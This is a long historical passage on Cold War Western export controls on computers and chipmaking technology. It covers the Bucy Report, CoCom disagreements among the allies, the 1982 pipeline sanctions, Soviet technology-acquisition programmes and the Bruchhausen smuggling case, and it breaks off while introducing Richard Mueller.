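The task force had little faith in promises of peaceful use. A machine that can make chips for civilian computers can make them for weapons too, and nobody can take knowledge back once an engineer has learned it. The task force therefore recommended that officials stop relying on end-use statements and inspections to justify exports of know-how or to keep manufacturing equipment out of military work.

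The ranking is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. The task force admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, though it was struck by how closely the four subcommittees agreed. But all four were made up largely of American industrial executives, whose firms would have gained from faster approval of product sales and tighter limits on rivals that sold know-how.

The claim that communist countries now mainly wanted know-how was only partly right. A Pentagon agency later studied what the Soviet bloc had asked to buy since 1984. Its list, which Grotegut reproduces, includes equipment for making large-scale integrated circuits, but also personal computers and disk drives.

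### A shorter list with stricter controls

The task force wanted to change the existing controls as well as add know-how to them. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day. About a tenth were for exports to communist countries, and the department finished only about 35 percent of those within three weeks. The task force thought that officials spent too much time on ordinary products. It suggested answering 90 percent of all requests within ten days and another 8 percent within two months, leaving 2 percent for longer study. It accepted that some harmful sales would get through.

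It also recommended that officials distinguish between small improvements and breakthroughs. If the buyer was behind but following the same line of development, the gap would narrow anyway as methods spread, and the United States could sell a technology once the buyer had little to gain from it. Breakthroughs were easier to protect because few people understood them and firms guarded them carefully, so the United States should refuse to sell any key element of one.

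The Defense Science Board task force wanted to cut CoCom's list drastically, but it also wanted the United States to stop sending strategic know-how to any member that let it reach a communist country. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland would get only technology that the United States was willing to give communist countries directly. The plan also faced a legal problem, because some CoCom members could control exports of products but not of technical data.

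### The Military Critical Technologies List

In the summer of 1976 the Pentagon began to turn the advice into a list. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) describes the plan. Officials would name broad fields, and groups of government and industry experts would pick out the critical technologies in each. The Pentagon would then work out which parts of their design, manufacture, use, testing and maintenance export rules could control. After considering foreign availability and Soviet capabilities, it would draw up a list of products and information to embargo.

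The first version, finished in January 1979, named 15 fields, including large computers, computer networks, software, telecommunications, advanced optics, sensors, and the design and manufacture of chips with large-scale integration, meaning many components on one chip. By later that year, the expert groups had made some progress on nine of them.

Congress acted before they had finished. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, it endorsed the task force's recommendations and, as Wallerstein and Snyder describe it, called for controls to shift from end products to know-how, keystone equipment and turnkey factories.

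The list grew broad partly because it started from whole fields, such as "software" and "telecommunications", on which banks and airlines depend as much as armies do. Item 1565 had covered only one kind of machine. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that officials had found it easier to tell civilian from military buyers when they controlled products rather than technologies, because the same underlying technology serves both.

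Some people supported the list because they expected it to reduce the number of controlled items, while others supported it because they expected it to extend the controls. Some Pentagon officials saw it only as an internal guide to judging licence applications. OTA reported fears that officials would be reluctant to remove items and that the resulting list would be at least as long as the old one.

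Officials could expect criticism from Congress if they removed a machine from the control list and it later turned up in a Soviet weapons plant, but keeping a harmless machine on the list mostly annoyed exporters. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, this scrutiny encouraged a "better safe than sorry" attitude.

The argument about know-how was also hard to limit, because if using a computer builds militarily useful skills, almost any computer sale transfers some know-how. The task force had observed that even commercial computers gave Soviet programmers and managers experience they could later use for military work. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this observation as a case for controlling such computers. In the Bucy Report itself, though, it helps explain why safeguards could not work, and the task force wanted lighter controls on product sales.

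### CoCom's entries for chips and chipmaking equipment

CoCom had restricted chipmaking equipment before the Bucy Report. Its entry 1355 dealt with machinery for making electronic components. An early version, from a time when radio makers still used vacuum tubes, covered most stages of semiconductor production:

- equipment for purifying or processing semiconductor materials, except one type used for germanium
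- masks, which are the stencils that carry a circuit pattern, and the equipment for making them
- equipment for creating a light-sensitive pattern on the semiconductor's surface, an early form of lithography
- machines for slicing, dicing, testing and sorting
- bonders and welders

The entry also covered equipment specially designed to make any silicon transistor, whether or not the transistor was under embargo. CoCom was therefore already stricter about this equipment than about the transistors it made. The task force added the argument that controls should give priority to such equipment and the teaching that made it useful.

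The controls tightened most sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. CoCom stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, so a Soviet factory could no longer get a listed chipmaking machine by persuading the members that the machine would be used for civilian work. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, the Reagan administration extended the American controls to more technologies in the 1980s and pressed the other members to follow the common list more closely.

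CoCom eventually set performance limits for finished chips, as it had for computers. By 1991 it had stopped controlling ordinary dynamic-RAM memory chips, but it still controlled fast processors. A rule in the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, brought American controls into line with CoCom's last changes. It covered microprocessors that handled 32 bits or more at a time and reached 80 MTOPS. A single chip at that speed was about three times as fast as the best computer that CoCom had judged available outside its member countries in 1991.

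A limit on chip speed becomes outdated just as a limit on computers does. The early version of entry 1355 avoided this problem because it named bonders, masks and dicing machines without saying how good they had to be. But it therefore covered old and new equipment alike, and ordinary equipment stayed controlled until CoCom's members agreed to release it.

### Could governments control know-how?

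Officials could measure a computer by its processing data rate, but they had no similar measure for what an engineer learned during a factory visit. OTA noted that there was no generally accepted definition of technology. It also listed ways of transferring technology that were mostly beyond government control, including student exchanges, published technical data and the dismantling of purchased machines. Controls on scientific knowledge would have raised constitutional problems in the United States.

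The task force's partial answer was that manufacturing detail was "hard earned and hard learned" and that firms were unlikely to pass it on by accident. Teaching a factory's staff to make chips takes years of contact, and a licence or joint venture involves a contract that officials can examine. This answer is good for turnkey factories but poor for individual consultants, since the task force conceded that the government might not know what the consultants were doing.

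A second objection was that the importing country might not be able to absorb the know-how. Herbert Fusfeld, research director of the mining company Kennecott Copper, compared technology transfer to an organ transplant, which fails if the body rejects it. OTA cited a car plant that Western firms had built on the Volga. The plant had not transformed the Soviet motor industry, and Soviet officials were negotiating with Western firms again to modernise other plants. This resembles the earlier example of a country that can only run its production line as delivered. But the Soviet armed forces had first claim on skilled people and good equipment, so the car industry's disappointing results are limited evidence about military chipmaking.

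The controls also imposed large costs on civilian trade. Wallerstein and Snyder cite figures showing that in 1985 American firms exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods under individual licences, around 40 percent of all US manufactured exports. A consultant to the National Academies estimated that export controls cost the American economy a total of about $9.3 billion that year. These figures cover all dual-use controls, so they do not isolate the cost of controlling know-how.

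In fairness to the task force, governments had followed only half its advice. They added controls on know-how but kept many of those on finished products, including the limits on computer speed. Ruth Davis, a former Pentagon research official, told Congress in 1979 that experts could identify the small set of technologies on which American military superiority most depended. She blamed the slow progress on a lack of resources and saw no technical or institutional obstacle. OTA was less confident, because deciding what was critical required judgement as well as technical facts. It expected complaints about what any list included or left out, and thought officials would still have to examine some sales one by one.

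The task force had also acknowledged that the United States was no longer the only source of advanced technology. In 1987 an expert panel under General Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, went further and concluded that stringent controls could help American security only in the shrinking number of cases where no other country had the technology, according to a draft reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Some panel members also questioned the Pentagon's estimates that the controls had saved billions of dollars in defence costs.

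## Why did the allies disagree, and how did that loosen the controls?

By the 1970s the United States needed its allies' help to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, but the allies had more to lose from the controls. West Germany, France, Britain and Japan depended more on foreign trade than the United States did, and all four sold machinery to communist countries. They agreed with Washington that nobody should sell weapons to the Soviet Union, but disagreed about computers, machine tools and other dual-use goods. CoCom handled this mainly by approving more and more exceptions to its list of controlled goods.

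### What each government wanted

American officials took a broad view of what could help an army, and the United States had the longest national control list of any member. But American computer makers led the world and wanted to export. They were often the preferred or only supplier of computers on CoCom's list, so the United States asked for exceptions more often than any other member, even though it argued for the strictest embargo. Time magazine doubted that the Soviet market was worth much to these companies, because Moscow lacked the hard currency for large purchases.

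Britain wanted customers for the computer industry it had subsidised. According to Gong, a government programme in the 1960s covered about half of private firms' research costs on high-performance computers. In January 1969 British officials told the State Department that they could accept stricter limits on component technology and production equipment, but not on finished computers. American policy moved to much the same position five years later. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, a summary of research by the historian Frank Cain, reports that the United States kept Britain engaged in CoCom with a compromise that let it sell slower computers to the East but strictly controlled its sales of faster ones.

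West Germany was the largest Western supplier of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, but its main interest was in machinery, and computers made up less than 1 percent of its exports to the East. According to *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, another chapter of the OTA's 1979 study, about a third of West Germany's machine tool exports went to communist countries, and the government credited Eastern trade with 300,000 jobs. West Germany also hoped that trade would improve its relations with East Germany. West German law presumed that firms were free to export, so the government had to show a real danger to national security to refuse a licence, and the exporter could sue over a refusal.

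French officials objected more to following an American lead than to the controls themselves. One told the OTA that France wanted to "judge for ourselves about how to protect France from the Russians". The officials wanted CoCom to agree on general guidelines and stop examining sales one by one. France also had a commercial interest. Its officials said Soviet orders had revived the country's struggling machine-tool industry.

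Japan tried to stay on good terms with both the Soviet Union and China, a policy its diplomats called evenhandedness. It needed raw materials from both and had little power to win political concessions from either. From 1972 to 1977 it sold the Soviet Union more calculating machines, including computers, than any of its main Western competitors. CoCom was still useful to Japan. If China or the Soviet Union asked for ships or aircraft with an obvious military use, Japan could point to CoCom's list and refuse without appearing to take sides.

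In 1977 West Germany supplied 34 percent of Soviet high-technology imports, Japan 17 percent, France 11 percent and Britain 2 percent. So even a complete American embargo would have left the Soviet Union with most of its suppliers.

### How exceptions multiplied

The value of the exceptions that CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. American prices rose by about 80 percent over the same decade, so the real increase was roughly elevenfold. Computers were the largest group, with about 63 percent of the total in 1977. That share is approximate because the study's figures for computers and for all goods are inconsistent. For 1974, they show $120 million of approved computer sales but only $119 million of approved sales of every kind.

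The number of requests did not rise steadily:

| Year | Requests | Of which American | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

Governments withdrew the remaining requests or were still waiting for a decision. The OTA wrote that the United States filed about half of all requests. That is close to its share of approvals over the decade, but it filed only 39 percent in 1977.

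The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed in 1977, and none of the 31 was American. CoCom approved 85 percent of that year's American requests and 72 percent of everyone else's. Part of the difference may be because Washington reviewed its own firms' applications thoroughly before sending them to Paris. But to the allies, the United States seemed to block other countries' sales while getting its own approved.

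The low number of refusals makes the committee look more permissive than it was. In 1976 governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of sales that CoCom approved. Some difficult cases never reached the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it raised the matter directly with other governments.

Exceptions had once helped the United States avoid punishing its allies. The Battle Act of 1951 required a president to have grounds for continuing aid to a country that had shipped embargoed goods, and an approved exception provided them. By the 1970s, exceptions had become a routine way to sell embargoed goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

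Disagreement in CoCom also weakened the controls that the United States applied to its own firms. An American company wanted to sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union, and a committee of officials unanimously recommended refusing the licences. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, several foreign manufacturers had comparable machines, and attempts to control them through CoCom had failed. The government approved the sale four months after the committee's recommendation, although the officials who reviewed it knew that the machines would probably ease Soviet military shortages of bearings. President Nixon visited Moscow between the recommendation and the approval, so foreign competition may not have been the only reason.

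Members also applied the rules differently. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland. The OTA thought that the sale had probably helped the Soviet Union make semiconductors, and that American controls would not have allowed it. It did not say what the French had supplied, so its judgement is hard to check. But West German officials took the risk of Eastern Europe passing technology on seriously enough to advise against selling it anything they would not sell the Soviet Union.

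### The quarrel over re-export licences

If a European machine had American parts, its maker might need permission from Washington as well as from CoCom. A West German case in CoCom usually took about three months, but could take up to two years if it also needed an American re-export licence. German firms found the outcome hard to predict, because Washington's list was longer than CoCom's and American officials sometimes refused licences for political reasons.

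The United States was also slow to review other members' requests in CoCom. GAO auditors examined 76 requests that other members had submitted in 1977. They found that the United States delayed more requests than any other member, and for longer. They also found that its delegates in Paris often could not explain the delays. Some American export control officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines.

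Many Europeans suspected that the delays were deliberate. French officials complained that American companies could sell to the East through their European subsidiaries while Washington held up competing French exports. They also accused members of blocking sales of any product those members could not yet make, then dropping the objection once they could. American executives complained instead that lax allies let communist buyers get the technology anyway while American firms lost the orders. The OTA warned that charges on both sides might be unfounded. It noted that by 1979 Europeans were becoming more willing to blame American bureaucracy for the delays.

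Re-export rules gave Washington power over allied firms because so much of their technology was American. But the rules also encouraged those firms to find other suppliers. A computer maker that replaced an American component with a Japanese one could avoid a two-year wait. If enough firms did this, American suppliers would lose business and Washington could no longer control the finished products.

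### The Sperry-Univac sale

In 1978 Soviet officials reportedly chose Sperry Univac, an American computer maker, to build a message network for TASS, the Soviet news agency. The network would also carry foreign reporters' stories from the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Allen (1978), in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, valued the computers at about $20 million. Pentagon and CIA officials feared the Soviet armed forces could adapt the system for military communications. Soviet officials replied that the United States could not logically demand more freedom for Western reporters while denying TASS better equipment.

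President Carter refused the licence that July, but his stated reason was the trials of Soviet dissidents. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* valued the cancelled computer sale at only $6.8 million, so the two estimates may cover different amounts of equipment.

The West German and British governments discouraged their firms from bidding for the contract. France did not, and a group of French companies won it for $20 million. CII-Honeywell Bull would supply an Iris 80 computer, three subsidiaries of Thomson-CSF other equipment, and Steria the software. Carter reversed his decision in April 1979, too late for Sperry Univac. The Soviet Union may have lost some time, since the French system would not be fully working until 1981, after the Games.

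Two of the three European allies had followed Washington's lead, but TASS needed only one willing supplier. Carter's reason for refusing the sale also made allied support harder to win. The West German foreign ministry said publicly that it would never tie exports to events inside the Soviet Union, and West German law gave it no way to do so. Allied governments had agreed to use CoCom against military threats and refused to use it for political ends. French officials criticised Carter's refusal even though French firms had profited from it.

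### Computers for China

During the Korean War, the allies put stricter controls on trade with China than on trade with the Soviet Union. They ended this "China differential" in 1957 but introduced a new one in 1969. According to Gong, the new version simplified licensing for sales to the Soviet Union but withheld the easier treatment from China for 42 items, to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. Japan had already told the State Department in October 1968 that tighter controls on computers for China were unacceptable, but the American delegation in CoCom wanted members to sell China no computers on the control list.

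Within a few years China had become a customer that Western firms competed for. In 1972 a Japanese computer company suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take computers to Beijing as gifts. His government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it. In March 1973, 349 British companies took part in an exhibition in Beijing, and the Chinese government launched a plan to spend $4.3 billion on foreign factories and machinery. After that year's oil crisis, Japanese and British businessmen offered China exploration technology in the hope of buying its oil. Two subsidiaries of Control Data, one French and one Canadian, bid against each other to supply the oil-survey computer that President Ford eventually approved.

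By March 1975 CoCom's members had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers. Some sales bypassed the committee. In 1972, for example, the French used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles.

Members also argued about who had the right to license a sale. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang, China. Japan objected that it should make the request itself, because IBM Japan would assemble the computer and the main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany, which had had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, took Japan's side. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one for the same computer, and CoCom approved it.

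That November, West Germany asked to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities, and Japan reluctantly agreed because it had no compelling reason to object. Japanese officials complained that the United States and Britain put diplomacy ahead of CoCom's procedures, but went along with preferential treatment for China.

The United States was by then coming to see China as a partner against the Soviet Union. In February 1979 the State Department decided that allies should privately discuss sensitive sales to China with Washington and keep any special arrangements out of CoCom's discussions. In March 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed that CoCom openly favour China. Norway and the Netherlands quickly agreed. The French delegate wanted more discussion, but also asked the United States to approve three French sales to China that it had been holding up.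 Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands wanted to make sure no other communist country would get the same treatment.

West German officials warned in 1979 that CoCom might collapse if it favoured China. CoCom survived, but China could now buy some computers that were too powerful to sell to the Soviet Union. Computers made up 22 percent of the American export licences processed for China in 1979 and 41 percent in 1981. In May 1982 Japan and the United States agreed to let China buy the Hitachi M-180 and the equally advanced IBM 3033, both powerful enough to help with nuclear weapons work.

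Gong argues that competition among the allies weakened the controls. Competition explains why the allies were ready to loosen them, but American diplomacy better explains when they did. Commercial pressure certainly led to a steady stream of requests for permission to sell, but any member could block a sale, so large changes needed American agreement. The main ones followed Nixon's opening to China and the American break with Moscow after 1979.

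### How the neutral countries came in

Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland could undercut CoCom by selling their own products or by letting buyers resell goods from CoCom members. West German officials admitted in 1979 that controlled technology might reach communist countries through Austria, Switzerland and Sweden, and that they had few ways to prevent it. British officials had reviewed their controls on sales to third countries in 1978 and decided that they worked. Britain and West Germany required a formal promise that the goods would stay in the buyer's country, but France apparently did not.

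CoCom at first relied on informal understandings with these governments. Sweden and Switzerland avoided sales that might cause a serious confrontation with CoCom members, but neither wanted to commit formally. American re-export rules gave them another reason to be careful.

Under a 1985 amendment to its export law, the United States could give a country outside CoCom the same licensing treatment as a member if that country adopted comparable controls. By the early 1990s American regulations listed four neutral countries, Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, as cooperating with CoCom. The arrangement suited them because each government could control exports under its own law without joining a Western committee. But they had to police their own firms more strictly to keep easy access to American technology.

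### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The United States had tried once before to stop a Soviet pipeline. In November 1962 it asked its allies not to sell the Soviet Union large steel pipe for a line that would carry oil to Eastern Europe. It made the request through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not stop their sales. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected Washington was really protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

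Twenty years later the dispute was about a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. West Germany, France and Italy wanted another source of energy, and their firms wanted orders for equipment. President Reagan opposed the project. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, he restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, even for existing contracts. A British manufacturer with an American licence could face American penalties for completing an order that was legal in Britain.

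European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts, and companies in France, Britain, West Germany and Italy did so. The United States then penalized several of them. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Europeans also thought the policy hypocritical, according to the OTA's 1983 follow-up study. Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain, the one export in which the United States dominated the Soviet market, while asking Europe to give up sales that mattered more to Europeans.

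Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies on trade with the Soviet Union. Some observers claimed the sanctions had significantly delayed the pipeline, but others doubted it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

CoCom had not embargoed this equipment, so the dispute did not directly change its rules on computers. But the sanctions rested on the same claim of authority over foreign goods as the re-export licences that allied computer makers already resented. Similar claims still cause friction over chipmaking equipment. The Reagan administration told Congress that it was still winning tighter controls in CoCom case by case. The OTA thought the other members were unlikely ever to adopt the American view fully.

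### The allies' case for a short list

European and Japanese officials wanted to keep CoCom but have it concentrate on goods with a clear military purpose. They thought a shorter list would be easier to enforce. The 1,087 requests in 1977 averaged about 21 per weekly meeting. With fewer listed items, officials could have spent more time on each dangerous sale and on checking what happened after delivery.

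A short list was also easier for governments to defend at home. A manufacturer might accept losing an order for missile parts, but was more likely to look for a way around the rules if a foreign competitor could supply the same office computer. French and German officials added that companies were already careful because they did not want to create future competitors by selling their latest technology, and that they watched for rivals who broke the rules. The OTA was less sure that self-interest would lead companies to protect their own industries, let alone military security.

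Some Europeans doubted that technology was the right thing to embargo. They argued that the Soviet Union could always make some kind of equipment, however primitive, but could not produce wheat after a bad harvest. Others thought trade would make Moscow more dependent on the West, whereas an embargo would push it towards self-sufficiency, as the pipe embargo had done.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* finds some support in CoCom's history for keeping the control list short. The controls worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members agreed on a narrow embargo, and became harder to enforce in the 1970s and 1980s. But the number of listed items fell slightly between 1965 and 1976, so a longer list cannot explain the rise in exceptions. Détente was increasing trade and ordinary computers were becoming faster than the limits allowed, and cutting entries from the list would not have changed that.

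American supporters of strict controls had a serious objection to a short list. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that modern armed forces depend on computers, machine tools and many other industrial products, most of which a list limited to obviously military goods would leave out. It warned George H. W. Bush's administration that West Germany and other members were challenging American leadership of CoCom, and that the Soviet Union would obtain important military technology if they succeeded. A short list would not have guaranteed compliance either, since the machine tools in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair of the 1980s were plainly under embargo.

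The OTA asked officials and businessmen in Europe and Japan whether things would be different without CoCom. They generally answered "yes, but not much". They expected their governments to keep controlling weapons. They also expected sales of dual-use goods to rise, though not vastly, because communist countries had too little hard currency to pay for them.

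## How did restricted computers and chipmaking equipment reach the Soviet bloc?

CoCom's members could review only the sales submitted to them for approval. The Soviet bloc also got restricted computers and chipmaking equipment through spies and through Western dealers who lied about where the goods were going. A typical dealer set up a front company in the United States, bought the equipment as a domestic customer, shipped it to Western Europe under a false description, and sent it east from there.

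Soviet officials ran two programmes to acquire Western technology. Through one, they ordered single machines and documents, mostly for engineers to study and copy. Through the other, they bought equipment in quantity for factories. The fullest official account of both is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which the US government published to persuade Western companies and allies to take the problem seriously.

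### Ordering samples to copy

The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, ran the first programme. Its members were the heads of the main arms-making ministries, and it coordinated all Soviet weapons development. An order went through these steps:

1. A design bureau in one of 12 industries asked for a particular machine, component or document.
2. The VPK approved the request, gave it a priority and set aside money. In the late 1970s it had about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases, which the Americans equated to $1.4 billion.
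3. It assigned the request to one or more collectors. The main ones were the KGB, which handled civilian foreign intelligence, and the GRU, the intelligence branch of the Soviet general staff. East European intelligence services worked for both.
4. A state committee for science and technology processed what the collectors brought back, and the ministries reported on how they had used it.

Soviet ministries made precise requests for American technology. In the mid-1970s, the ministry that built large computers wanted technical documents on three models of the IBM 370, with operating system data no older than 1974. The order went to the KGB and listed IBM as the source. In the early 1980s, the electronics ministry asked for an American memory-chip tester from Fairchild/Xincom.

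By then the VPK was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them, wholly or in part. The rest usually stayed on the list and were often met later. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet about 70 percent of any year's requests within three years. The true figure was probably lower, because the remaining requests would tend to be the hardest to meet.

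The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners were responsible for 60 to 70 percent of the fully met requests for Western technology, and about 90 percent of those Soviet officials rated most important. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, and the KGB's technology branch had nearly 300. Many posed as trade officials or science attachés. Others worked in Western factories as "acceptance engineers", who inspected goods the Soviet Union had ordered. They might stay for a year or more, which gave them time to steal production data.

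About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified. But about three-quarters of the items that Soviet officials valued most were probably classified, embargoed or under some other government restriction. Western governments had therefore restricted many of the items that mattered most to the Soviets, but had not stopped them from getting those items.

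### Buying for production lines

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the second programme. It supplied factories, so it needed many copies of the same machine. Computers and chipmaking equipment made up nearly half of the illegal diversions that Western governments detected.

In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which alter its electrical properties. They also got ten mask aligners, which position the circuit patterns, and three chip testers. The next year they got almost a hundred more machines. By the early 1980s, the Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in Soviet hands, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to testing the finished chips. This total includes equipment that was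 never controlled, so it overstates how much the Soviets obtained by breaking the embargo.

Soviet buyers purchased what they could openly and turned to illegal channels for what they still lacked, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). The agency estimated that the equipment acquired both ways, if combined, had the capacity to make all the high-quality chips the Soviet armed forces needed, though actual output could be much lower.

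Soviet officials left much of the illegal work to independent Western dealers. The two sides usually agreed the contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch them. The Soviet buyers paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller produces the agreed documents. The dealer then chose the front companies, the route and the false papers, and sometimes installed and serviced the equipment. If customs officers caught him, Soviet officials were unlikely to be nearby. By the mid-1980s, American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in such deals.

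The manufacturers seldom knew that their equipment was going to the Soviet bloc, unlike the companies in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair. American law also gave front companies some protection. The CIA pointed out that a communist-owned company chartered in the United States could legally buy controlled equipment and study it there. It broke the export law only if it tried to send the equipment or related data abroad without a licence.

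A new control could simply move a purchase from the open market to the black market. Until 1980, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of the very pure silicon used in electronics. When Western governments restricted the sales, it kept buying silicon through dealers.

In its 1985 paper, the Pentagon concluded from the two programmes that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting know-how, because Soviet buyers mostly asked for equipment and had lasting uses for it. This contradicted part of the Bucy Report, which had ranked machines sold without instruction well below training and turnkey factories. The Soviet shopping lists are good evidence of what the buyers wanted, but they may have asked for machines because a front company could deliver a machine more easily than it could arrange years of teaching by the manufacturer.

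### Where the figures came from

All these figures are American. The 1985 paper attributes them only to information that the United States and its allies had obtained directly. Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's technology branch, was an important source. French intelligence ran him under the code name "Farewell". He gave the French thousands of pages of documents in 1981 and early 1982, and France shared them with Washington.

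The figures for the VPK programme are more reliable than an outsider's estimate because they come from the Farewell documents, which originated in the organisation that did the collecting. But KGB officers had reason to exaggerate their successes to the VPK, and the US government chose what to publish while it was pressing its allies for stricter controls. The count of 2,500 machines, which belongs to the second programme, is harder to judge because the Pentagon attributed its knowledge of that programme to "numerous sources and data" without naming them.

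### The Bruchhausen network

One large smuggling case is documented in records that do not depend on intelligence sources. Werner Bruchhausen, a West German electronics engineer, controlled a group of companies in southern California and West Germany that investigators called CTC, after one of the California firms. Anatoli Maluta, a naturalised American who had served in the US Air Force, ran the California side with Sabina Dorn Tittel. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the record of five days of hearings, describes the case in detail.

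From 1977 to 1980, CTC bought more than $10.5 million of electronic equipment and sent over 300 shipments abroad without the proper licences. Maluta typically bought goods in one company's name and exported them in another's, so the buyer that a manufacturer had checked did not appear on the export papers. Most shipments went to West German firms that Bruchhausen controlled or worked with. From there they usually travelled through Switzerland or Austria to the Soviet bloc.

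In January 1980, for example, Maluta ordered a computerised drafting system from California Computer Products for designing chips. It cost $90,360, and he told the salesman it would end up at Fort Huachuca, an American army base in Arizona. The export papers listed it as typesetting parts and tables worth about $4,091. The shipment flew from Los Angeles through New York to Düsseldorf. By then customs officers were following it, and they found it at Düsseldorf airport with new papers for a freight forwarder in Zurich.

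Lara Baker, a computer specialist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, examined CTC's records for the investigators. He concluded that the goods included everything needed for at least one complete chip factory: saws for cutting silicon, mask-making equipment, furnaces, lithography tools, testers and packaging machines. He estimated from the air waybills that CTC had made about six times as many illegal exports as prosecutors listed for the trial. The invoices support his view that the buyers were following a plan. They are weaker evidence that the factory ever worked well, and Baker doubted the Soviets had enough trained people to run it around the clock.

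CTC's secrecy also made the equipment harder to maintain. Fairchild sold CTC seven of its Xincom memory testers between 1977 and the end of 1979. Maluta would not let Fairchild's staff in to install or repair any equipment, and CTC bought no maintenance contracts. He ordered spare parts, but the final users had to keep the testers running without Fairchild's engineers.

The trade was very profitable. In August 1979, one of the German firms signed a contract to sell a Xincom tester to a Soviet trading organisation for $1.5 million, delivered to Moscow. That month Maluta ordered eight Xincom systems from Fairchild for a little over $1.3 million, or about $165,000 each. If the contract covered only one similar machine, the Soviets were paying about nine times the American price.

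### Three years of warnings

American officials received five warnings about CTC before they began a serious investigation.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | An anonymous letter to the US consulate in Düsseldorf alleged false export papers and a plan to supply a complete chipmaking system | None until 1978 |
| February 1978 | A second letter named the companies and the Swiss freight forwarder | The State Department sent both letters to the Commerce Department, which did not investigate |
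| April 1979 | Perkin-Elmer reported that CTC had ordered a Micralign lithography machine, for which the Soviets were said to be offering millions | An agent questioned Maluta, who cancelled the order |
| January 1980 | Fairchild reported that CTC would not let its staff inspect the testers | Agents followed this up in March |
| February 1980 | Watkins-Johnson, a maker of radio receivers, asked why CTC kept changing its name | An agent interviewed the company in March and began checking Maluta's claims |

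The first letter had described the plan to equip a chip factory almost three years before anyone acted on it. Fairchild had also made enquiries, and its sales manager reported that the FBI and defence intelligence officials saw no reason to refuse the sale. They had apparently found nothing against Maluta personally, but that did not show where the testers were going.

Maluta had told several suppliers that their equipment was for Fort Huachuca. Robert Rice, a Commerce Department agent, called the fort, and officials there found no record of any contract with Maluta or his company. A federal prosecutor in Los Angeles thought the case was too big for Rice to handle alone and brought in the Customs Service. Investigators let the drafting system leave the country so they could follow it. They replaced another shipment, high-pressure furnaces for making chips, with sand. In May, June and October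 1980, American and German customs officers raided CTC's offices and found the contract with Moscow.

Prosecutors tried two of the network's leading figures in 1981, but Bruchhausen stayed in Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) explained that he remained free because illegal trading was not an extraditable offence. A California court eventually convicted him of a different crime, wire fraud, on 15 counts. In May 1987, almost ten years after the first anonymous letter, the judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him $15,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*.

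Prosecutors had asked for 20 years, partly because they feared that Bruchhausen was still running the business from prison, as the Los Angeles Times' *20-Year Prison Term for 'Techno Bandit' Urged; Ongoing Exports to Soviets Cited* reported. He later tried to escape from a federal prison in Florida in a helicopter that the authorities had supplied, and a court gave him another 30 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

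### The VAX computers of 1983

Richard Mueller, another West German, had a larger business. The Office of the Secretary of Defense believed he had worked for Soviet bloc buyers since the early 1970s and had once controlled more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983, he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

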